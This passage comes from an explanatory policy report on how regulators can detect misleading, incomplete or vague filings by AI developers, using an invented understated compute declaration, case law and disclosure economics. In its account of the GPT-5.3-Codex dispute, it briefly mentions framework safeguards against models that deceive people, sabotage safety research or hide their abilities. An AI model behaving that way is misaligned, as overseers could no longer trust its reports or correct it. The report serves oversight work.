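The boundary and the definition each leave out some of M's compute, so a reviewer has to discover both omissions to see that M is above the threshold. A reviewer who finds out about only the second site, or only the reinforcement learning, will put M at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and decide that it is below the threshold, although the full total is 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP.

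The choice of period doesn't change M's total, but it misleads the reader about how long the campus would need to train another model to 10^26 FLOP. Training would take nearly 15 months at 13% of capacity, but less than five at 40%, the campus's actual rate since opening.

Every filing leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. The developer also said nothing about its cooling system or its failed experiments. The facts in the table matter because each would change what the authority concludes from the reply, which is roughly what lawyers mean by a "material" fact. A sentence that misleads in this reply could be harmless in answer to a different question. If the local electricity company had asked how many accelerators the northern campus holds, the reply's first sentence would have been a good answer.

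### What the AI laws prohibit

The laws differ in which faults they name.

| Rule | False or incorrect | Misleading | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: information about general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: reply to a simple request about an AI system | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| EU: reply to a request by decision about an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California and New York: statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework | Yes | Yes | Not named |
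| New York: statement of identity and ownership | Yes | Not named | Not named |

*Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove that a provider meant to deceive it. The Act does not define "misleading", but the word appears beside "incorrect", so it presumably covers some correct statements.

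If the AI Office had formally asked the developer for M's total training compute, the reply would be incomplete, because it leaves out the second site and the reinforcement learning. This is easier to prove than that the reply is misleading, since the AI Office only has to compare the answer with the question and needn't show what a reader would have believed. But if the AI Office had asked only for the results of outside tests, the developer could say that the fourth sentence supplied them all, and the case would depend on whether that sentence was misleading.

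Whether an accurate declaration misleads therefore depends largely on how the authority words its request. Article 91 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the Commission to specify what information it wants and state why it wants it. Stating the purpose makes it harder for the developer to argue later that it misunderstood what a figure was for. A developer may let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible if the information they supply is incomplete.

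The EU rules are more complicated for AI systems, the products built on top of models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under Article 75a of the EU AI Act, *Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the Office can seek information about such a system through a simple request or a request by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. A request by decision is more formal and must warn the company that it can also be fined for incomplete information. Mondaq describes the same difference and notes that requests about general-purpose models are always binding.

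For example, suppose the developer sells a chatbot built on M, and the AI Office asks five questions about it. The developer answers one fully and openly declines to answer the other four. This reply is incomplete but not misleading, so the developer should be safe from a fine if the AI Office asked by simple request, but open to one if it asked by decision. If the developer instead answers a question about testing with the fourth sentence of its letter, it risks a fine in both cases.

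Article 75c of the EU AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given "in reply to a request", without distinguishing simple requests from other requests. Taken literally, it would allow a fine for an incomplete answer to a simple request. A company fined on that basis could object that the notice it received had warned only about incorrect or misleading answers. The objection seems strong, because a company that may refuse to answer a simple request at all should be able to answer it in part.

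The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans misleading statements only on certain subjects. When a developer describes the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or its handling of that risk, it may say nothing "materially false or misleading". For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exception by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis.

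The ban clearly covers the sentence about biological weapons, which is a statement about catastrophic risk. It may not cover the three sentences about computing. The state could argue that implying M is too small to regulate is also a statement about its risk, but that stretches the wording. The developer would still commit an offence, because a model above 10^26 operations needs a transparency report, but the offence would be the missing report, not the misleading letter.

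New York's final text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words as California's, including the good-faith defence. According to the National Law Review's summary, an earlier version covered misleading omissions as well as statements, but only in the documents the Act required and only if developers acted "knowingly". The final version drops both limits, which helps the state, but it no longer mentions omissions and gives developers the good-faith defence.

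Two older parts of New York's General Business Law, which also contains the RAISE Act, suggest how a court might treat that change. The franchise provision, *Fraudulent and unlawful practices*, separately prohibits wilfully leaving a required material fact out of a filing. A developer could argue that the legislature would have banned omissions just as explicitly in the RAISE Act if it had meant to. The advertising provision, *False advertising*, supports a broader reading of "misleading". It requires a court deciding whether an advertisement is misleading to consider how far it "fails to reveal facts material in the light of such representations". If a court read the RAISE Act the same way, an omission that distorts a statement would count as misleading, but complete silence would not.

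New York's penalty for inaccuracies in a large developer's statement of identity and ownership is narrower. According to the New York State Senate, it applies to "false information" and does not mention misleading information. A recent Supreme Court decision shows why that difference could matter.

### Literal truth in American courts

No court has yet applied these AI laws to a letter like the one about M. Federal cases on other statutes would not bind a state court interpreting its own law and have no force in the EU, but they show how much depends on the wording of a ban and on who worded the statement.

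*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned testimony that Samuel Bronston, a film producer, gave at a bankruptcy hearing for his company. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston himself had kept an account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn more than $180,000 from it. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the perjury statute covers statements the witness doesn't believe to be true, not true statements that imply something false, and that a lawyer who gets an answer to a different question should notice and ask again.

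If the developer had given its reply about M under oath, the third sentence would probably not expose it to a perjury charge, because the authority asked about the model's total and the developer answered about one stage at one site. Answering only "8.3 × 10^25" would be much riskier. In a footnote, Burger considered a witness who is asked how many times he entered a shop and says five when he had entered it 50 times. Burger doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because an answer's truth depends on the question.

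Another footnote limits how far the decision applies to written filings. Burger noted that the law of fraud is stricter about selective truths because the person making the statements generally chooses and arranges them, whereas the questioner largely controls what a witness discusses. Someone writing a filing is closer to the speaker in a fraud case than to a witness. An authority can send further questions, but it may take weeks to do so, or never notice that it needs to.

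Later courts have also narrowed the literal-truth defence. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1753* describes a case in which repeated questions had made the broader subject clear to the defendant. In another, the court held that a witness can't justify a false answer by inventing an unstated assumption that would make it true. A developer that answered "no" when asked whether M had passed 10^26 operations couldn't easily defend itself by saying it had meant only the northern campus.

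The letter about M is closer to the Supreme Court case *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, he disputed a bill for about $269,000, which included interest, and said that he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that prohibits false statements meant to influence the federal agency collecting the debt. The lower courts held that misleading statements were enough to violate the statute. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute covers only "false" statements, and a misleading statement can be true. One of the justices' examples was a surgeon who tells a patient that he has performed a hundred of these operations, when 99 of the patients died.

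The developer mentioned one of three parts of M's training, much as Thompson mentioned one of three loans, so it would have a good defence under a law that prohibits only false statements. That defence could still fail, because the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a jury could find Thompson's words false in context. Thompson conceded that they would have been false as an answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

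The decision also supports a broad reading of the AI laws. The Court pointed out that many statutes prohibit "false or misleading" statements, and that "misleading" would be redundant if it added nothing to "false". By that reasoning, a developer in California can't defend a statement about catastrophic risk just by showing that every word was true.

In the securities case *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For instance, an investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful would probably assume that it had asked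 a lawyer.

Suppose the letter about M had ended with "We believe that M is below the threshold", and the director who signed it believed this but had never asked the reinforcement learning team for its figures. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, the statement would be misleading, because a reader would assume that someone had added up the figures for all of M's training.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders complained that a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil had not told them about a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. The Court held that the anti-fraud rule they relied on covers half-truths but not pure silence. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because the speaker leaves out a fact needed to put it in context. The letter about M is a half-truth because the developer chose to discuss the model's training and left out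 two parts of it. If the developer had never mentioned M to anyone, that would be pure silence, and an authority could act only if the developer had a separate duty to report.

These securities rules protect investors, but they could apply to an AI developer that repeats its filings in a prospectus or annual report. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) reports that the enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, said in October that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. The law firm argues that a company with real technology and real customers can still mislead investors about its finances.

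Finally, 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully deceive the federal government. One clause covers false statements, and another covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts have generally convicted for concealment only when the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. Because the statute concerns federal matters, it would not normally apply to a letter sent to California or New York. If the proposed federal reporting rule had taken effect and the developer had sent its letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule could have created that duty. Prosecutors would still have had to show that the developer hid the second site on purpose, which would be hard without evidence such as an email suggesting that the letter leave it out.

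### Experiments on misleading by telling the truth

Psychologists call the deliberate version of this behaviour paltering: actively using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiation. In its survey of executives taking an advanced negotiation course at Harvard Business School, more than half said they had paltered in some or most of their negotiations.

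One scenario was the sale of land that was worth more to a buyer who planned commercial buildings. If the seller asked about the buyer's plans, a buyer with commercial plans could palter by replying that it had only ever built homes. Across the experiments, negotiators who paltered tended to get better terms than those who told the whole truth. But their talks were also more likely to fail, and their reputations suffered if the other side found out.

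The two sides also judged paltering differently. People who paltered tended to focus on the truth of their words, while the people they had misled focused on the false impression. Those who had been misled judged paltering more harshly in answer to a direct question than when the other person had volunteered the statement.

This suggests that a company's staff may sincerely defend a misleading filing because they remember checking every sentence. A reviewer should therefore not take their confidence as evidence that the filing is fair. The results also give authorities a reason to ask direct questions, since a filer who evades one faces worse consequences if the evasion is discovered.

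These results may not apply to company filings, because the participants were individuals bargaining with one another, whereas several departments and a lawyer may work on a company's filing. Harvard also revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers of hers, a finding she disputes. Harvard's published findings did not concern this study, but an independent replication would be useful.

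### How to review a filing that may mislead

The court cases and the experiments both suggest that reviewers should ask precise questions rather than rely on the impression a filing gives. The five steps below show how, using the letter about M as an example.

1. State the question that the legal rule depends on. Here it is whether M's training used more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
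2. Write down what a reasonable reader would infer from the filing. From this letter, the reader infers that the northern campus did all the training, that 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP is the total, and that the laboratory tested the released model.
3. For each inference, list the facts that would overturn it. Another site may have taken part, training may have continued after the stated stage, or the laboratory may have tested a different version.
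4. Turn those facts into closed questions, which the developer can answer only with yes, no, a number, a date or a name.
5. Compare the answers with records that someone made for another purpose.

The second step is easy to skip, but it is important to do it before asking the developer anything, because once the developer has explained itself, the reviewer will find it hard to remember what the original text implied. It also helps to have a colleague who hasn't seen the rest of the file write down the inferences, since a specialist may know that "pre-training" is only one stage and not notice that others would miss this.

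For the letter about M, the fourth step could produce these questions:

- How many operations did M's training use in total, at all sites and in all stages up to its release?
- Did any accelerator outside the northern campus take part in that training?
- On what date did the campus begin operating, and what was its average utilisation from then on?
- Is the file that the laboratory tested identical to the file you released?

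None of these questions leaves room for an answer that is accurate but beside the point. If the developer answers "no" to the second question, its statement is false, and the authority no longer has to prove what a reader would have inferred. Each question should cover only one thing. If a reviewer asks whether another site "took part in and completed" the training, the developer can truthfully say no when the site took part but did not complete it.

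The reviewer should ask for the total compute before asking about its parts. The declared figure is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP below the threshold. If the reviewer asked only whether any other site or stage used more than that, the developer could truthfully answer no, because the second site and the reinforcement learning each used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts M over the threshold.

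For the last step, useful records include the laboratory's dated report, the lease for the fibre connection, the campus's monthly electricity readings and statements to investors, because the people who wrote them were probably not thinking about a compute threshold. None of these records is conclusive. The fibre lease, for example, shows that the two sites could exchange data quickly. It doesn't show that they trained a model together, but it gives the reviewer a reason to return to the second question. For AI systems under Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff to explain them.

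The procedure can uncover only what the reviewer thinks to ask about. Ending with an open question, such as whether the developer knows of any other fact that would change the answer, makes it harder for the developer to claim later that nobody asked. Reviewers can't question every sentence in every filing at length, so it makes sense to start with the inferences that would change a legal decision. The procedure also depends on the filing containing definite statements, so wording too vague to test needs a different response.

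### Honest disagreement about training compute

A developer may leave some compute out of its declared total because it believes the law doesn't count it. Erben and colleagues warn that the AI Act's term "cumulative compute" needs clarifying, partly because frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a new version of an old one. They add that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Most developers of models that reason at length before answering have not published how they divide their compute between stages, so outsiders can't easily tell what is normal.

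Whether M's total reaches the threshold can depend on whether the developer's definition of reinforcement learning compute includes generating attempts. Suppose that M wrote 50 attempts for every one it learned from, all of equal length. At the earlier figures of 2 operations per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token learned from, generation took 100 of every 106 operations. If the developer counts only the learning, the reinforcement learning comes to less than 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25. Even with the second site included, M's total then falls from 1.13 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

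In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count the discarded attempts. California's statute includes computing "for" reinforcement learning but gives no further detail. The more natural reading covers the attempts, because the model would have nothing to learn from without them. A developer could make the weak but not absurd argument that writing an attempt is the same operation as answering a user, and that only the learning changes the model.

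Updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer trains M for another 5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result as M 1.1. California requires the developer to include later "material modifications" in the model's total, so if this update is material, the total for M 1.1 is about 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP, not 5 × 10^24. But the statute does not define "material", so a developer that updates its model every few weeks will have to decide each time whether the update qualifies.

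In such cases, the authority can judge the developer's choice of method separately from its failure to disclose it. If the developer writes "9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding the generation of attempts during reinforcement learning", a reviewer who disagrees with the exclusion can ask for the missing amount and add it. The developer may have miscounted, and it may owe the state a transparency report, but it has not misled anyone about what it did. If it gives the same number without the qualification, the reader will assume the number includes everything.

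### Intent and good faith

Laws differ in how much the developer's state of mind matters. A federal concealment charge requires a knowing and wilful act. The EU can fine a developer for negligence. In California and New York, a misleading statement is excused only if it was both honest and reasonable. If the person who described M's biological weapons test had honestly forgotten that it predated the reinforcement learning, the statement would be honest but probably not reasonable, because someone could have compared the two dates in a few minutes.

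Reviewers rarely have direct evidence of intent, but changes between filings can suggest it. If the developer included both sites last year, when its models were far below the threshold, and only the northern campus this year, the reviewer should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as a new team preparing the filing from a different list. The suspicion is stronger if the developer still describes the two sites to investors as a single cluster.

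Strict enforcement could also make developers say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, worries that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because any statement might later count as misleading. Burger raised a similar concern in *Bronston*, that honest witnesses may be unwilling to testify if the penalties for perjury are too severe.

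The concern is more serious for interviews and blog posts than for filings. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments whatever its lawyers advise, but its researchers don't have to discuss their worries in public. The good-faith exception protects a researcher who gives an honest and reasonable view that later proves wrong. Whether it reassures companies will depend on how the first cases go.

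An authority can reduce the risk further by making it easy to correct a filing. California and New York already let developers amend an incident report when they learn more. An authority could allow the same for compute figures and treat a prompt correction as evidence of good faith. The developer of M could then report the second site and the reinforcement learning as soon as someone noticed they were missing, without having to admit that it had misled anyone.

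## What can be done with a vague filing?

A vague filing gives the reviewer nothing to contradict. If a developer writes that it "takes the security of its models very seriously", it could still defend that sentence after an inspector found the model weights on an unlocked laptop.

### A test for vagueness

A reviewer can test a sentence by asking what finding would show it to be false, and whether the authority has a realistic chance of making that finding. If there is no such finding, the sentence is vague. These three invented sentences describe how a developer protects the weights of one model:

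| Sentence | Finding that would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| "We apply robust safeguards to our model weights." | None, because the developer decides what counts as robust. |
| "Only authorised staff can reach the weights, and we review access regularly." | A break-in by an outsider. An unexpected employee on the access list would not be enough, because the developer could say that it had authorised that person, and "regularly" fits any interval. |
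| "From 1 March to 31 May, at most 40 employees could read the weights, each needed a hardware key, and the security team checked the access list every seven days." | A 41st account, a login without the key, or a gap of nine days between two checks. |

The authority can check the most detailed sentence, though it may be false or leave out something the authority needs. For instance, it doesn't include whether those 40 employees could copy the weights to a laptop.

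Figures can also be vague. "Training used on the order of 10^26 FLOP" is compatible with logs showing 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. A range of 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP passes the test, because logs adding up to 1.5 × 10^26 would contradict it, but it leaves open whether the model is above California's threshold. The reviewer therefore also has to ask whether every figure consistent with the statement would lead to the same legal decision.

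Real documents often mix vague and testable wording. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it calls for "robust internal processes and controls". That wording is too vague for any finding to show that a company lacks them. The accord also calls for an independent board committee to oversee auditors' reports, and whether a company has one can be checked. It sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, so the significance of a clean audit depends on what the auditor tested.

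### How specific developers' frameworks are

The test is worth applying to the frontier AI frameworks that large developers publish, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

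These scores also reflect things other than specificity, such as whether a company has a senior risk officer. But the researchers gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", and several criteria explicitly call for numbers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

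No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest one possible standard, which is that users succeed in less than 1% of attempts to get past the safeguards.

Some frameworks have become vaguer over time:

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
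| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, contact with law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |

Even the earlier DeepMind threshold contained an "e.g.", but a measured doubling would have been hard to dismiss. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, and their internal practice may not have changed. As Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell an improvement from a retreat unless the company explains the change. Anthropic published its reasoning at length when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. California now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

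The scores are limited as evidence. They depend on judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They also measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% and Meta 5%. A company can also break a specific promise. xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document.

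### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, an ambiguous passage in a framework led to a public accusation that OpenAI had broken California's law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, a safety report published with the model, where it wrote that it was treating the model as High but did not have "definitive evidence" that it reached that level.

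The framework attaches safeguards to a High rating in cybersecurity, including some against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against such behaviour. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

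OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

On the Midas Project's reading, an authority could prove a breach with only the model's rating and a record of the safeguards in place at release. On OpenAI's reading, it would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. This extra condition makes the commitment much harder to break, or at least to prove broken. The Midas Project argued that the uncertainty counts against OpenAI, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

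The timing is awkward for OpenAI because it published the clarification together with the model it excused from the safeguards. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people often notice an ambiguity only when a rule first applies to a real case. But OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, so that nobody had to guess which reading it had followed.

California's Attorney General declined to say whether the office was investigating, and the office does not appear to have announced any outcome since. Fortune (2026) reported that in July experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same type of safeguard.

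The case also shows a weakness in laws that hold developers to frameworks they write themselves. These laws give developers a reason to prefer loose wording, because a developer can hardly break a promise of "robust" security but can break a promise of seven-day access checks by missing one. California's good-faith exception adds to this incentive, because a developer with an ambiguous framework can more easily argue that its claim to have complied was reasonable.

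### Real uncertainty and self-protection

Vague wording is sometimes honest. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon, so a developer that declared it to be 0.3% would be making the figure up. But reviewers have trouble telling a developer that doesn't know from one that is hiding something, because both can use the same words.

An oversight body can compare a vague filing with what other companies have written. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had achieved, and combined these into a "peer ceiling". For risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. For risk analysis, which includes setting measurable limits on risk, the ceiling was 39% and the median 17%. The researchers suggest that companies could copy existing governance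 practices, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. A developer that is vague about who approves a release therefore has a weaker excuse than one that is vague about the probability of a catastrophe.

Security is another area where precision is possible. Amazon's framework names the encryption standards it uses, so other companies could presumably name theirs.

A reviewer can also compare the filing with what the filer has disclosed elsewhere. If a company tells its investors exactly how many accelerators it has bought but tells the authority only that it has "significant" computing resources, it knows the number and has left it out. Suspicion is also reasonable when a filing gives favourable test results to one decimal place but describes the others as "broadly in line with expectations".

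A developer can be specific about what it does not know. It might write, "We have no reliable test for long-range autonomy. We ran three indirect tests on 14 January, the model failed all of them, and we will repeat them by 1 June." This leaves open whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy, but the authority could check almost everything else in the statement against test records. If the developer had written only that it "gave autonomy appropriate consideration", the authority would not know whether the developer had run any tests.

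### Withholding detail from the public

A developer that knows the answer may still word it vaguely to keep it confidential. A public list of the people who can access the model weights would help a thief choose whom to target, and an exact count of accelerators might help a competitor.

These reasons are much weaker when the reader is an authority that must keep the information secret. The developer can publish a general description and give the authority the full version. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a comparable division in American export controls. The government publishes the thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies can work out whether the rules apply to them, but keeps its own assessment methods classified.

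Sometimes a developer has a case for withholding detail even from the authority. Officials can leak documents, and an office that collects every developer's security plans is worth attacking. For the most dangerous material, such as step-by-step results from a weapons test, the developer could keep the file on its premises but would still have to show it to an inspector, who would take away only a note of what it contained.

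### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, readers should assume the worst about information that a well-informed party withholds.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its score and can publish it or say nothing, but can't publish a false one. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 3, the developers with 4 and 5 will do better by publishing. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The remaining average is 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 has no reason to publish, so readers should infer that a silent developer has a score of 1.

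The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a developer says its score is "at least 2", the reader should assume exactly 2, because a developer with a 3 would have said "at least 3".

Readers can infer bad news from a vague filing only if the developer has the information, readers know it does, and publishing it has no drawback for the developer. A company that never ran a test has no score to hide, and one with trade secrets may stay silent about good news. Readers must also know which answer the filer wants them to believe. For training compute, that depends on the audience, since a developer may want to look small to a regulator and large to investors.

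Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, so withholding could benefit senders. The senders seem to have understood this, because their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

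Senders can gain from this mistake. If they hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2 after every silence is half a point too high on average, and a sender with a 1 gains a full point by saying nothing.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI filings also get little feedback, since they seldom learn what lay behind a blank answer. But they are professionals with time to think, so they may do better than players in a laboratory. According to VoxEU, policymakers should help customers to understand "the sound of silence". An authority could do this simply, with a cover sheet that lists every question the filer did not answer.

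### Why interested parties use broad words

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that nobody could publish a false score. But in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender who can say anything without penalty to a reader who can't check it. They showed that the message becomes less precise as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. The authority wants the strictness of its oversight to equal the risk, while the developer wants it to be 10 points lower. If the authority believed exact figures, a developer whose model has a risk of 60 would report 50, so the authority can't rely on them.

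The most informative arrangement that gives developers no reason to misreport has just two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The authority responds by setting strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, either 35 or 85. A developer with a risk of exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either level, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Developers with lower risks prefer 35 and those with higher risks prefer 85, so both send the accurate message.

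If the outcomes the two sides want differ by b points, the maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 100. This assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome it wants.

| Difference in points | Most messages possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

If an authority demands an exact risk score that it can't check, it will get an exact number but learn no more than it did from "below 70". To learn more, it has to ask questions whose answers a record could contradict, which brings the situation closer to the one Grossman and Milgrom described.

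### Forms, ranges and definitions

The simplest remedy is a form with fixed fields and units. Instead of asking a developer to "describe" its computing, the authority could ask for entries like these invented ones:

| Field | Entry | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP, all sites and stages | 1.4 × 10^26 | Accelerator logs |
| Does the total include discarded attempts? | Yes | Reinforcement learning logs |
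| Sites used | Two, with addresses | Cloud invoices |
| Date of the version that outsiders tested | 12 January 2026 | The laboratory's report |

Forms are easy to compare, and software can reject an impossible entry as soon as it is submitted. But forms also lock in what their designers understood when they wrote them, as happened with the measure of server capacity in the European energy database.

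A less visible drawback is that companies learn to write for the form. A developer can fill every box with the least that counts as an answer and say nothing about a risk that has no box. The framework scores show how this could happen. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for promising outside audits and then hire weak auditors. On 16 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five they regard as leading in model capabilities got the best score. One explanation they offer is that companies under less pressure to carry out their commitments can more easily publish ambitious ones. An authority can add an open question and change some fields from year to year, but every change makes filings harder to compare over time.

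When a figure is uncertain, the authority can ask for a range and the reason for it. A developer might forecast that a training run will use between 9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, because it won't know its utilisation until the run starts. A developer could abuse this option by giving a range so wide that it can't be wrong.

Statisticians have a scoring rule that discourages needlessly wide ranges. If the developer claims to be 90% sure of its range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true figure falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose the run uses 11 × 10^25 FLOP. In units of 10^25 FLOP, a range of 9 to 12 scores 3, a range of 5 to 20 scores 15, and a range of 8 to 10 scores 22. The method works only for quantities that someone later measures. An honest developer will still miss about one time in ten, so the authority shouldn't treat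 a single miss as a false declaration.

The authority can also define the terms itself. If California had tied "long-range autonomy" to a named test and a pass mark, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about a test result. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 are a step towards this. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, but they are not yet law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

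Official definitions go out of date, and National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Developers can also train models for a named test, and a model that fails it may be dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover. An authority could limit these problems by defining only the terms that trigger a legal duty and reviewing the definitions every year.

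### Follow-up questions and adverse inference

The reviewer can send a vague filing back with questions, as the EU's AI Office can do formally. Ideally, the reviewer quotes the vague sentence and asks the developer to name a record that would show it to be false. If the sentence claims strong access controls, for example, a developer that has them can answer easily. If the developer can't name any record, it has in effect conceded that the sentence has no content.

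The authority can ask follow-up questions about a problem it didn't foresee, but this is slow. If twelve developers each describe ten subjects and three of each developer's descriptions are vague, the authority has to conduct 36 exchanges, each of which may involve lawyers on both sides. A developer that wants to delay can also give another vague answer. The questions also show the developer what the authority doesn't know.

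An authority can use adverse inference: if a filer doesn't answer a proper question, or answers it vaguely, the authority assumes that the true answer is the unfavourable one. This puts the filer at a disadvantage for delaying. Under American trade law, when the Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign company sells goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, it may draw adverse inferences in choosing among the facts available if the company does not cooperate to the best of its ability. The European Commission does something similar when it rejects a provider's unsubstantiated arguments that a model poses no systemic risk.

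Such a rule makes up for the weakness that Jin and colleagues found, because reviewers no longer have to rely on their own scepticism. But it is fair only if the filer has the information. Suppose 20 developers describe their training compute as "substantial". Twelve are above the threshold and would rather not say so, and eight are small companies that never added up their figures. An adverse inference would correctly identify the twelve, but it would also wrongly treat the eight small companies as above the threshold.

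The authority can reduce these errors by announcing the rule in advance, applying it only to facts that the law required the filer to record, and letting the filer overturn the inference by supplying the figure. The consequence should also be modest. Treating a model as above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise is easier to justify than a fine. The rule could not be used in criminal cases in the United States, where prosecutors may not ask a jury to hold a defendant's silence against him.

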